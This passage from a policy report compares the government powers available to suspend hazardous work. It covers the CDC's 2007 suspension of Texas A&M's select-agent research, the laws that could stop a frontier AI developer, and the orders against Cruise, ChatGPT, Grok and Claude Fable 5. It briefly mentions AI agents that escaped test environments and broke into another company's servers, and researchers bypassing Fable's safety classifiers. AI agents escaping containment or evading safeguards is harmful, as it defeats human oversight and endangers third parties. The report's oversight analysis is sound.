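The program regards its small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may be right, but the number would also be small if inspectors were reluctant to impose their strongest measure. The incident reports provide a partial check. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses and 273 releases, and 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment, none of whom fell ill. Most of the losses were record-keeping errors. Unregistered laboratories, such as clinical laboratories that had found a select agent in a patient's sample,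 submitted 190 of the release reports, and the program has no registration to suspend in those cases.

That leaves 83 reports of releases from registered laboratories and no suspensions. A director who promptly reports a release is therefore very unlikely to lose the institution's registration over it, and so has less reason to conceal one. Even an illness may not lead to suspension. A release in 2023 made a worker ill, which is a ground for suspension under the program's guidance, but the program suspended nobody in 2023 or 2024. Either officials used their discretion or the worker belonged to an unregistered laboratory.

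### What has to continue during a stop

A laboratory ordered to stop all work still has pathogens in its freezers, so some staff must continue to maintain its locks, alarms, access lists and inventory. The March 2021 letter required a count of every vial, so staff had to handle the stock. A suspension order should therefore specify who may still enter and for what purpose.

Infected animals are more difficult to manage because they can't be kept in a freezer until the suspension ends. Staff must either care for them in containment or kill them and dispose of them safely. Both options require working ventilation, protective equipment and sterilisation of waste. The laboratory must also keep the animals in its records. In 2021, one laboratory had to report the loss of an infected mouse, even though its cage mates had most likely eaten it.

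Health checks must continue too, because a worker exposed before the order may develop symptoms weeks after it. The checks can also reveal unreported exposures. When CDC inspectors examined Texas A&M's records in 2007, they found raised Q fever antibodies in 17% of the staff who had been in laboratories studying the bacterium that causes the disease, according to the AVMA. Raised antibodies suggest that a person was exposed, but not necessarily that they became ill. An institution that cut medical monitoring to save money during a suspension would lose this kind of evidence.

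### Texas A&M: from the first infection to the order of June 2007

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M caught *Brucella* while cleaning an aerosol chamber, a device for exposing animals to airborne bacteria. The university later acknowledged that the worker was not authorised to handle *Brucella* and that the laboratory was not cleared to do the experiment. In April 2006, tests showed that three other workers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, the Q fever bacterium. The university reported none of this to the CDC at the time.

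The cases came to light because the university was competing for a new federal biodefence laboratory. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, was examining the competitors' safety records and requested documents under Texas's public information law. Texas A&M then reported the *Brucella* case in April 2007. The Q fever exposures became public only in late June, when the Sunshine Project disclosed them.

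In its defence, the university said it had believed it only had to report confirmed illnesses. That belief could explain why it did not report the Q fever exposures, since its interim president said none of those workers had become sick. But it does not explain the *Brucella* case, which was a confirmed illness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* later used the episode to teach students about reasons for public distrust.

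CDC inspectors visited the university from 16 to 18 April, and on 20 April the agency ordered it to stop work with *Brucella*, a group of bacteria. The order resembled what the program now calls an immediate action order. Work with all other select agents continued for another ten weeks. On 30 June, after reading the university's responses to the inspection and learning of the Q fever exposures, the CDC extended the order to every select agent on the campus. It also threatened to revoke the university's permission permanently, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *CDC Suspends Texas A&M Bioweapons Research*.

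With hindsight, the April order was too narrow. The CDC had stopped work only with the pathogen named in the complaint, although inspectors had already found serious deficiencies in biosafety and security generally. Failures to train staff, control access and report exposures are unlikely to affect only one species of bacterium. An official considering a limited order should ask whether the cause of the incident is also limited. If that isn't yet known, it is safer to begin with a broad order and let parts of the work resume as inspectors clear them.

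### The July inspection and the long wait

The CDC sent 18 investigators to the campus from 23 to 27 July. An ordinary select agent inspection is a much smaller undertaking, lasting three business days on average in 2021. The agency completed a 21-page report on 31 August. Among its findings, as CIDRAP News summarised them:

- people without approval had gained access to select agents at least seven times;
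- three vials of one agent were missing;
- the aerosol chamber opened directly into the laboratory;
- staff who worked with *Brucella* had not received the appropriate blood tests;
- the university could not properly document the repairs it had made after earlier inspections.

The last item probably matters most in deciding whether to trust the university again, because it meant that earlier inspections had found faults and nobody could show that the university had corrected them. The Sun Journal reported that scientists also appeared to have carried out high-safety experiments in rooms approved only for storage.

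Robbin Weyant, who directed the CDC's select agent division, said work could resume only after a return visit confirmed that the university had addressed every issue in the report. He also offered technical help with the repairs. The condition was strict, but he set it two months after the order, whereas the laboratory in the March 2021 case received a list of repairs in its letter on the day of the suspension.

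The university had hoped to resume by the end of the year, but in late December the CDC refused, and the chancellor, Mike McKinney, said the agency had given him no indication of when it would lift the ban, according to American School & University's *Texas A&M can't resume biodefense experiments* (2007). McKinney had supported the suspension in the summer, and his later complaint was reasonable. An institution can accept an indefinite stop while it repairs its faults, but after months of repairs it needs to know what remains to be done and when an inspector will come.

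### From a $10,000 offer to a $1 million settlement

The health department's inspector general handled the penalty. In September 2007 the university offered to pay $10,000, slightly below the usual range for select agent violations, which was about $12,000 to $50,000 according to Katsnelson's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. The largest exception had been the $450,000 that the University of California paid after shipping anthrax incorrectly.

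The inspector general's office could fine Texas A&M up to $500,000 for each violation, and a spokesman said there had been more than a dozen, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The maximum fine was therefore more than $6 million. The office's archived penalty records list 13 kinds of failure in the case. The first four concern the Responsible Official and include failing to understand the regulations and failing to ensure that the university corrected faults found in its annual inspections. Some of the 13 had happened more than once, so the office might have counted more violations.

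On 20 February 2008 the university announced that the inspector general had accepted its new offer of $1 million, then the largest penalty for select agent violations. That was 100 times its first offer and less than a sixth of the possible maximum. Elsa Murano, who had become president about six weeks earlier, told reporters that she had proposed such a large sum so that the university could resume its biodefence work sooner. She also wanted other institutions to know what to expect if they let their standards slip.

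Asked whether the university acknowledged the breaches, Murano answered, "Essentially, yes." But according to the inspector general's records, every institution on the list of settlements, including Texas A&M, contested the allegations and denied liability. The records also date the settlement to 16 August 2008, six months after the announcement, perhaps because the formal agreement took that long to complete.

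The suspension continued after the payment. Murano expected CDC inspectors to return in early March to check the repairs, and news reports of the settlement gave no date for resuming work. The full suspension therefore lasted at least eight months, and the suspension of *Brucella* work lasted more than ten.

### What the suspension cost and what it achieved

Murano said the suspended work made up 1% of the university's annual research spending of $570 million, or about $5.7 million a year. Eight months of that work would have cost about $3.8 million. This is only a rough measure of the loss, since the university still paid many of the salaries and running costs, and some experiments could resume later. But it suggests that the suspension affected the university considerably more than the fine, which equalled about two months of spending on select agent work. The university paid the fine from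 its research compliance funds.

Other losses are harder to measure. The university led a national centre for animal disease defence with an $18 million federal grant. The EDU Ledger's *CDC Suspends Texas A&M Bioweapons Research* reports that Edward Hammond, director of the Sunshine Project, predicted the suspension would damage the university's bid for the new federal laboratory. A full suspension also stops the work of people who have done nothing wrong. The CDC raised concerns about four principal investigators, including the head of the *Brucella* project, but the June order applied to every scientist on campus who used select agents.

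The suspension achieved several things that the fine could not. It removed the immediate danger by stopping the experiments in which people could catch a select agent. It also gave the university a reason to complete every repair, because research could not resume until an inspector was satisfied. The university could have paid a fine and met its obligation even if the aerosol chamber still opened into the laboratory. The suspension probably increased the fine itself, too. The university offered $10,000 two months into the suspension and $1 million after nearly eight months, and its president said the reason was to resume research sooner.

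Murano's explanation also points to a danger that laboratories will think they can buy an earlier restart by paying a larger penalty. The restart and the penalty were formally separate, because the CDC's published conditions concerned only safety and a different office negotiated the penalty, but Murano evidently still thought they were connected. A regulator can reduce this suspicion by stating in the suspension order that resumption depends only on the repairs and that the penalty case will not affect it.

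It is uncertain whether the case deterred other institutions. Murano said the fine would set a new standard. Hammond doubted that a million dollars would have much effect and thought the publicity was "the biggest deterrent". The suspension, the fine and the watchdog's disclosures all generated publicity, so their effects are hard to separate. The Sunshine Project, rather than any official measure, had uncovered the infections, and it suspended its own operations in February 2008, the month of the settlement.

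### Agents that leave the list, and control through funding

The CDC could not issue the order of April 2007 under today's select agent rules. Three species of *Brucella* came off the list on 16 January 2025, according to the State Hygienic Lab's *Brucella Removal from Select Agent List* (2025), so a laboratory that works only with *Brucella* no longer has a select agent registration for the government to suspend. In 2023 these species were among the agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC. The bacteria can infect a worker as easily as before, and APHIS, the animal and plant health service in the Department of Agriculture, notes that the recommended biosafety levels remain the same.

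The government can also control such laboratories through their funding. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, mainly targeted research that makes pathogens more dangerous. It directed federal agencies to add enforcement terms to their life-science grants and contracts. Under these terms, an institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. Agencies can also treat a violation by one researcher as a violation by the employer.

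A five-year ban on life-science grants is a much greater threat to a university than a select agent suspension. Texas A&M lost the use of 1% of its research programme, whereas a grant ban would affect departments that have never handled a dangerous pathogen. A penalty this severe may deter well, but officials may hesitate to impose it for anything short of a disaster. It is also poorly suited to an emergency, because withdrawing a grant does not secure a freezer or keep a medical monitoring programme running. It has little effect on a company that pays for its own research.

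When the government owns a laboratory, it can stop the work over a concern about safety culture without having to identify a breach of any regulation. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted all research at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where scientists study Ebola and other highly dangerous viruses. The health department attributed this "safety stand-down" to problems with contract staff that had compromised the laboratory's safety culture. Only essential personnel could enter. The stand-down affected the work much as a full select agent suspension would, but it was a pause rather than a suspension because NIH was stopping its own laboratory.

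## Who has legal power to stop an AI developer

The Fort Detrick laboratory is government-owned and Texas A&M is registered, but a frontier AI developer is neither. An official who wants to stop one has to find a law that grants the power to do so, then check who may give the order, what they must establish first, whether the order covers training, internal use or release, and how the company can challenge it.

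### Being able to stop a system and having the power to order it

A law on stopping AI may require a company to build a way to halt its system, require the company to halt it in certain circumstances, or allow a public authority to order a halt. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines forty laws, technical standards and company policies for all three. Only a public authority's power to order a halt resembles the power the CDC used at Texas A&M.

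Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, found any binding provisions in only seven of the forty: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the AI Act, one of the South Korean acts and the Vietnamese law target an AI system while it is running. The others mostly suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it.

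The legal power to order an AI system's shutdown and the technical means to carry it out do not always exist together. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have a "stop" button or something similar. The system's user assigns a person to oversee the system and control the button, but no authority can order that person to press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a way to do it. An official could therefore lawfully order a shutdown that the company has no technical means of carrying out.

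Perez also tried to measure whether the means or the legal authority to stop an AI system is more often missing. He had two language models from rival companies classify 1,213 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 of those cases, a stop would have been possible but the means or the authority did not exist, and in 506 of the 632 the missing element was legal authority.

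This result depends heavily on one coding rule, which counted nearly all deepfakes and similar content spread on platforms as legal gaps. The finding was the opposite for agentic systems, where 30 of 35 lacked the technology. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, only six were software agents, and the data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The study therefore provides little evidence about frontier developers, but it does give a regulator a reason to ask whether a company can stop its agents before relying on an order to stop them.

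The order also needs to specify where it takes effect. Perez lists six places: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting the model does not cancel instructions it has already sent, and an agent that loses one tool may try another. Different companies often control these places, so an order addressed only to the developer may leave part of the activity running. Perez found no law that provides for halting several of them at once.

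### The European Union: Article 93

Article 93 of the AI Act is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to a general-purpose model itself rather than to the products built on it. The power it grants has been available since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Only the Commission can use it, because the Act gives the Commission exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

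Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" a developer to do any of the following where this is "necessary and appropriate":

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU;
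- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a risk, but Article 93 does not expressly require one before a recall, which is the most severe measure. A developer would probably argue that a recall without an evaluation is disproportionate, since a milder measure requires one. Disproportionality is a recognised ground for challenging EU decisions, so the Commission would be wise to carry out the evaluation first unless the danger is immediate.

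The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request, but a fine is its only direct means of enforcement. It cannot shut down a model itself or recall published model files.

The Commission can gather evidence in two ways before it acts. It can demand documents under Article 91, in a request that must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline (summarized in European Commission, *Article 91*). Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model, using independent experts and access to the source code where necessary (European Commission, *Article 92*). The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" before any Article 93 measure, in which the developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can make those commitments binding, which makes them the nearest EU equivalent of a laboratory's corrective action plan.

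By December 2026 the Commission had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg. So it had apparently not completed an evaluation of either company's models or requested any measure under Article 93, four months after that power became available and five months after the Hugging Face breach.

A company can challenge a binding Commission decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. A developer might find it harder to challenge an Article 93 request, because the Commission could argue that it has decided nothing until it imposes a fine. The developer would have a good counterargument, since refusing the request is punishable under the Act.

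National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, meaning products that use a model. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the authority can require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. It can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. Who can act depends on whether the fault lies in the model or in the product, so a regulator needs to establish this early.

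### What the US state laws allow

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 regulate frontier developers, but none appears to give an attorney general the power to suspend a developer's work. They mainly require companies to publish safety policies and report incidents, with civil penalties for failing to do so. Perez points out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act authorizes anyone to interrupt a model during or after a reportable incident. SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers.

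New York's legislature repealed and replaced the original text of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, before the law took effect. The original version let the attorney general ask a court for "injunctive or declaratory relief" as well as penalties, according to PYMNTS. The contents list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) places the current penalties in section 1427. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026) reproduces the old section on violations under its former number. A lawyer who wants to rely on the power to seek an injunction should first confirm that section 1427 still provides for it.

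Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce it, through civil penalties. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that neither California nor New York imposes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, and they must send a redacted copy of the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

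Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, comes closest to requiring a licence. A large frontier developer, defined as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in Illinois without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if the model changes owner or its information changes materially.

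A developer that let its statement lapse would be breaking the law if it kept training or running a model in Illinois. But under section 18, permission to continue depends on paperwork and a fee, regardless of the model's condition. A developer whose agents had just broken into another company could file its statement, pay the fee and keep running the model. New York's act has a section with the same title, "Large frontier developer disclosure", so officials there should check whether it works the same way.

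Perez concludes that the state laws impose only duties of reporting, assessment and disclosure, but his forty instruments do not include the Illinois law, which is a partial exception. Section 18 of that law requires a company to make a disclosure before it may lawfully operate at all. Illinois could turn this into a real licensing system by adding safety conditions to the required statement and letting the agency withdraw it. California would need a much larger change because SB 53 has nothing similar.

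California's AI Transparency Act, the only American law among Perez's seven, covers the labelling of AI-generated output. A developer that learns a customer has modified a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. If the customer keeps using the system, the attorney general can seek an injunction. California has no similarly specific procedure for stopping a developer that has lost control of an AI agent.

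### General consumer law in the states

State attorneys general have broader powers under laws that do not mention AI, and California is relying on such laws in its case against OpenAI. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act lets the attorney general seek an injunction against unfair and abusive business practices, according to Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026). Complying with applicable federal law is a defence, but this may not help a frontier developer much while no federal statute sets safety rules for its models.

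Under these laws, a judge gives the order after the state shows that a business practice was probably unlawful, and the company can appeal to a higher court. The order can cover any stage of the work that the unlawful practice involves, which is the main advantage over the AI statutes. But the state must fit a containment failure into a legal category designed for misleading advertisements and unfair contracts. The Hugging Face breach, for example, did not arise from anything OpenAI sold to Hugging Face.

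Perez leaves general remedies like these out of his count, along with the Texas AI act, which allows an injunction against further violations and, after a finding of violation, suspension of any state licence the business needs. His total of seven includes only provisions specifically about stopping AI. An attorney general therefore has other ways to stop a developer, though all of them are slower than an order from a regulator.

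### US federal law

The federal government's only tested power to stop access to a model is export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. The grounds for export control are national security or foreign policy. Perez notes that the order is unpublished and that the government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders can't tell what evidence the department thinks it needs.

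The order covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, so it restricted some internal use as well as public release. A similar order could in principle keep foreign staff away from a model still in training. American staff could still train and test the model, however, so such an order is poorly suited to containing an agent that is already misbehaving. The order is also difficult to appeal. If the department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court do not apply, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim.

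Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The relevant section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. The order does not remove powers that agencies hold under other laws, such as those used against Anthropic.

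### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Deception is often easier to prove, because the agency can compare what a company told the public with what it did. A developer that advertised secure testing while knowing that its agents kept escaping could face a deception case.

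The agency can order a company to stop a practice after an administrative hearing, and the company then has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. In urgent cases, the agency can ask a federal judge for an injunction while the hearing is pending. Most cases end earlier in a settlement, which can have severe terms. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. Perez cites the case as one example of regulators' power to halt.

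The Everalbum case shows that an FTC order can require a company to delete a model, not just take a product off the market. But Everalbum had agreed to the order, and its wrongdoing concerned how it had obtained and used photos. A frontier developer would fight an order to delete a model that had been very expensive to train. The FTC would also have to show why deletion was a suitable remedy for poor containment when better containment might be enough.

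In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of the leading AI laboratories. The agency can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce those demands, but the investigation does not itself require the laboratories to stop work. Any halt would require a settlement, an order after a hearing or an injunction.

### The White House accord and the federal bills

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives the government no power to stop an AI developer. President Trump, who signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, called it "morally binding". The accord recommends four layers of controls and audits: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez found nothing in it about halting, suspending or shutting down a system.

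The FTC might try to enforce the accord by treating a broken public promise as deception. This would be difficult because the signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the controls, which is closer to an opinion than a promise. A more specific statement by a single company, such as a published date for hiring an auditor, would be easier to enforce. The accord suggests that Congress or the states might later turn these steps into law.

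The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government a power it lacks, to order the shutdown of an AI system. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in July 2026 with one Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, and Congress has not enacted it. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular kind of use and shut a system down. The secretary of homeland security could order these measures after an incident that meets the bill's definition. The developer would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data. Perez describes the bill as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a system in operation.

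### South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has the broadest emergency power on paper. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the government and no agency is responsible for preparing to use it. The imminent-harm condition is also narrow, and agents breaking into a company's servers would not normally meet it.

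The newer Korean AI act, in force since January 2026, works more like ordinary regulation. The science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation only after an investigation finds that it has breached certain safety duties. Such an order may force the company to stop offering a system until it complies.

Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can order a stop during a transitional period if they determine there is a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

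China's rules focus on services and their content. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, require providers to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat, and to keep the relevant records. Regulators can order a provider to stop a service if it will not make corrections. None of these Korean, Vietnamese or Chinese provisions has its own appeal procedure, so a company would have to use the country's general rules for challenging administrative decisions.

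### Models still in training

Laws that stop a release are of little use against an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The Commission can't withdraw or recall a model that was never on the market, so Perez's reading of Article 93 as a power over market availability is right for those two measures. But the Commission's separate power to require a developer to reduce systemic risks is not expressly limited to models on the market, and neither is the developer's duty under Article 55 to do so.

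The Commission could therefore try to require better isolation of test environments, or a temporary stop to a dangerous kind of training, as a way of reducing risk. The developer would probably cite the Act's research exemption. The Commission's case would be strongest against a company that already sells a closely related model in the EU and weakest against one that has never released anything. Until a court rules on how the exemption applies, the Commission would do better to seek binding commitments on training than to order a halt that a judge might annul.

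Korea's emergency power arguably covers training too. Article 60 applies to anyone who "develops or utilizes" the technology, and the shutdown it describes includes the technology's operation as well as any service to outsiders. China's 2023 measures, by contrast, exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Vietnam's provision refers to an AI system in which a serious incident occurs, which could include a system being tested but does not clearly include a training run.

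Of the three American states, only Illinois has a law that clearly requires something of a developer before it may train a model. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If officials learned from these summaries that a model in training was dangerous, they would have no evident power under the act to stop the training and would have to go to court under another law. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run as well as the finished model and its derivatives, but the governor vetoed it.

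The most explicit rules on stopping training are in the developers' own policies, which the developers can rewrite. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches the framework's Critical level of capability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two of the three competitive situations the policy describes.

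### The laws compared

| Law | Who can order a stop | What they must find | Work covered | How the company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission, by a request backed by fines | Restriction or recall is "necessary and appropriate"; a mitigation request also needs an evaluation showing serious concern | Release; training and internal use are open to dispute | General Court |
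| California SB 53 | Nobody | Does not apply | None | Does not apply |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody directly; check section 1427 for an injunction | A violation of the act | Reporting and disclosure duties | State courts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody directly; the attorney general can seek penalties | For section 18, no current statement or an unpaid fee | Training, internal use and release in Illinois | State courts |
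| State consumer law | A judge, at the attorney general's request | An unlawful business practice | Any stage that the practice involves | Higher state court |
| US export control | Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy grounds | Foreign access at any stage, including by staff | Very limited court review |
| FTC Act | FTC after a hearing, or a federal judge | An unfair or deceptive practice | Any stage that the practice involves | Federal appeals court |
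| Executive Order 14,409 and the White House accord | Nobody | Does not apply | None | Does not apply |
| South Korea, informatization act | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Operation and services; arguably training | Refusal for good cause, then general procedure |
| South Korea, AI act | Science minister | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation | The activity in breach | General procedure |
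| Vietnam, AI law | Competent state agency | A serious incident, or a risk of serious harm for some older systems | AI systems; training is unclear | General procedure |
| China, 2023 and 2026 measures | Relevant regulators | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Services to the public | General procedure |

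## AI services stopped by government order: Cruise, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude Fable 5

In the best-known orders against working AI services, governments used powers outside the new AI statutes. California used driving permits, Italy used data protection law, Indonesia and Malaysia used their rules on online content, and the US government used export control. In several cases, the company then stopped more than the order required.

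### Cruise: a permit to suspend

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a driver. This gave the DMV much the same power over Cruise as the CDC had over Texas A&M.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

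The DMV suspended Cruise's two driverless permits, one for testing and one for carrying the public, on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. The department found that the cars were not safe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the day after the crash Cruise showed department officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

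Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging, although they knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive. That finding made little difference to the DMV, which had waited 10 days for the full video.

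Under the order, Cruise could still test its cars in California with a safety driver at the wheel. The order did not apply in other states, but two days later the company paused its driverless cars across the country. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software behaved after a crash. The DMV told Cruise what it would have to do to apply for its permits again.

The DMV did not fine Cruise. Three other bodies did, all because of what the company had reported rather than the injury itself:

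- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, approved a settlement of $112,500 in June 2024. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million on 30 September 2024 for crash reports that left out the dragging. Cruise also had to submit a corrective action plan.
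- Federal prosecutors obtained a criminal fine of $500,000 on 14 November 2024. Cruise admitted filing a false report, and the prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years.

The penalties total $2,112,500, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. In the spring of 2024 it resumed driving in Phoenix, and later in Dallas and Houston, with people behind the wheel. In September it announced a similar return to the San Francisco Bay Area. It had not regained its driverless permits in California when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, more than 13 months after the suspension.

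### ChatGPT in Italy: a list of conditions within two weeks

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, responded on 30 March with an urgent order under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The order barred OpenAI, with immediate effect, from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides citing the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for using that data to train its models and did not check users' ages.

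The order did not mention switching off ChatGPT, but OpenAI could hardly run the service in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked users there from 31 March. The company had 20 days to tell the Garante how it would address the problems.

On 11 April the Garante published the conditions on which it would lift the order. By 30 April OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it processed data, including for training;
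- rely on consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, rather than on its contract with users;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or erased;
- ask users in Italy to confirm their age before they could return.

The Garante gave OpenAI longer to make the changes that required more work. OpenAI had to start a public information campaign by 15 May and have a full age verification system in place by 30 September. Most of the April conditions were changes anyone could check by visiting the website. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after 28 days.

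The penalty came much later, in a decision dated November 2024 and published that December. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The Garante's lasting results therefore came from its earlier order and the conditions attached, which had changed the service within a month.

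### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia: blocking from outside

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. X limited the image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same on 11 January.

Malaysia's communications regulator had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, asking for technical safeguards. It decided to block Grok under the country's 1998 communications law because the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting harmful images. Indonesia's digital ministry acted under a 2020 regulation that makes online platforms responsible for keeping prohibited content off their services.

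Each government had internet providers in its own country cut access, so these blocks did not require the company's cooperation. That makes a block useful against a foreign company with no local office. But users in both countries could still reach Grok through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location.

Malaysia lifted its 12-day block on 23 January, after X told the regulator that it had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days, based on a letter from X describing the steps it had taken. The Indonesian ministry said it would keep testing the safeguards and would block Grok again if it found further violations. Neither government announced a fine when it restored access. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened their own investigations in January without stopping the service.

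### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the first three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with dangerous tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

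Anthropic had told officials several times that it was going to release Fable, and they had not objected, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department, which later issued the order, had tested Fable and approved it for launch.

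On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had shared the findings with the company first. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time and was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

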